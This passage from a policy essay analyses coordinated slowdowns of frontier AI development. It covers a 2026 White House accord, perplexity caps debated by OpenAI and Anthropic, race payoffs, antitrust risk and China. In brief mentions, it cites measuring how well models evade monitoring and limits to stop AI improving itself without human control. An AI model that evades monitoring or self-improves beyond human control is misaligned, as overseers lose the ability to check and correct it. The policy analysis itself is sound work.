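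Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the evaluators had begun work. This is a real change in behaviour, and it could raise rivals' confidence, provided they learn what the evaluators find. It doesn't show that Anthropic is developing AI more slowly, and it doesn't change the rewards for racing.

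On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

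The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, leaves legal penalties unchanged and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Regular meetings might help the companies form expectations about each other. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so their findings will reassure rivals only if the companies share them. Nobody has yet shown that a company changed its behaviour because of the accord.

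In November the discussion turned to what a shared limit would measure. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's own scores, although he said this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

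Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days later by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that pretraining loss does not measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan also thought that labs could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

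His objection about manipulation matters for the 68 per cent threshold. If a developer that breaks the limit can always produce a good score, its rivals learn nothing from seeing one, and their confidence does not change. Kaplan proposed also tracking a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Development might stay fast even if every lab obeyed a limit on perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that downloadable models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best downloadable models. If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

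The exchange changed behaviour, since Anthropic answered a competitor's disclosure with its own. Each company now has better evidence about where the other stands. Neither has shown that it slowed down as a result, and the rewards for finishing first haven't changed.

Amodei's November essay contains the proposal that would most clearly change payoffs. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pace development more generally. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. So far this is only an outline for legislation. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope in June that the world would have the option of a temporary pause.

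### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

Some critics think a promise to slow down if everybody else does is worthless because whoever makes it gives up nothing by making it. Outlook Business reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, accused Anthropic of promoting an option it did not intend to take, with its upcoming share sale in mind. The company had filed for the sale in the same week as its June statement. Quartz adds that Anthropic had already retreated from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

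The race payoffs support part of this criticism. At p = 0.6, a player who intends to choose Unsafe gets 48.6 if its rival trusts it and chooses Safe, but only 27.2 if the rival also chooses Unsafe. A developer that plans to race therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as one that plans to keep its word, and rivals should give the promise little weight. Admitting inspectors is more convincing because a secret racer has more to lose from inspection than an honest developer does. But a conditional pledge is meant to be safe to sign because it requires no sacrifice until others join. The June statement is weak because Anthropic would be free to change its mind even after they had joined.

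A binding agreement might be illegal in the United States. Felstead explains that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but automatically condemn agreements to restrict output. A joint pause could count as an agreement to restrict output, and it might fail even if a court did weigh its benefits, because the Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competition between engineers endangers public safety. Companies would also risk years of litigation and triple damages.

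The legal risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies, but still risky. Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. The legal risk is therefore lowest in an assurance game, where public statements and separate decisions are enough, and highest in a dilemma, where companies need enforcement.

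Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, because developers who stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect such a law soon. He also doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

Some forms of slowdown could protect established companies from newer ones. A common ceiling on capability stops the leading company first and gives others time to catch up, whereas a limit on everybody's rate of progress tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Auditors, resident evaluators and board committees take up a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. These effects give established companies a reason to favour some remedies over others, and regulators a reason not to let those companies write the rules, but they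 don't show that the danger is imaginary.

American law also can't bind developers in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control. Suppose one unsafe rival is enough to do the damage in the race at p = 0.6. A developer then needs to be 68 per cent sure that all its rivals will be safe, and it can't be if it is only 50 per cent sure of a foreign one, however much it trusts its rivals at home.

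Amodei proposes negotiating with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. If the restrictions keep Chinese developers far enough behind, American companies could slow down somewhat without losing their lead. That would leave more time to reach an agreement, but China might be less willing to sign one that left it behind.
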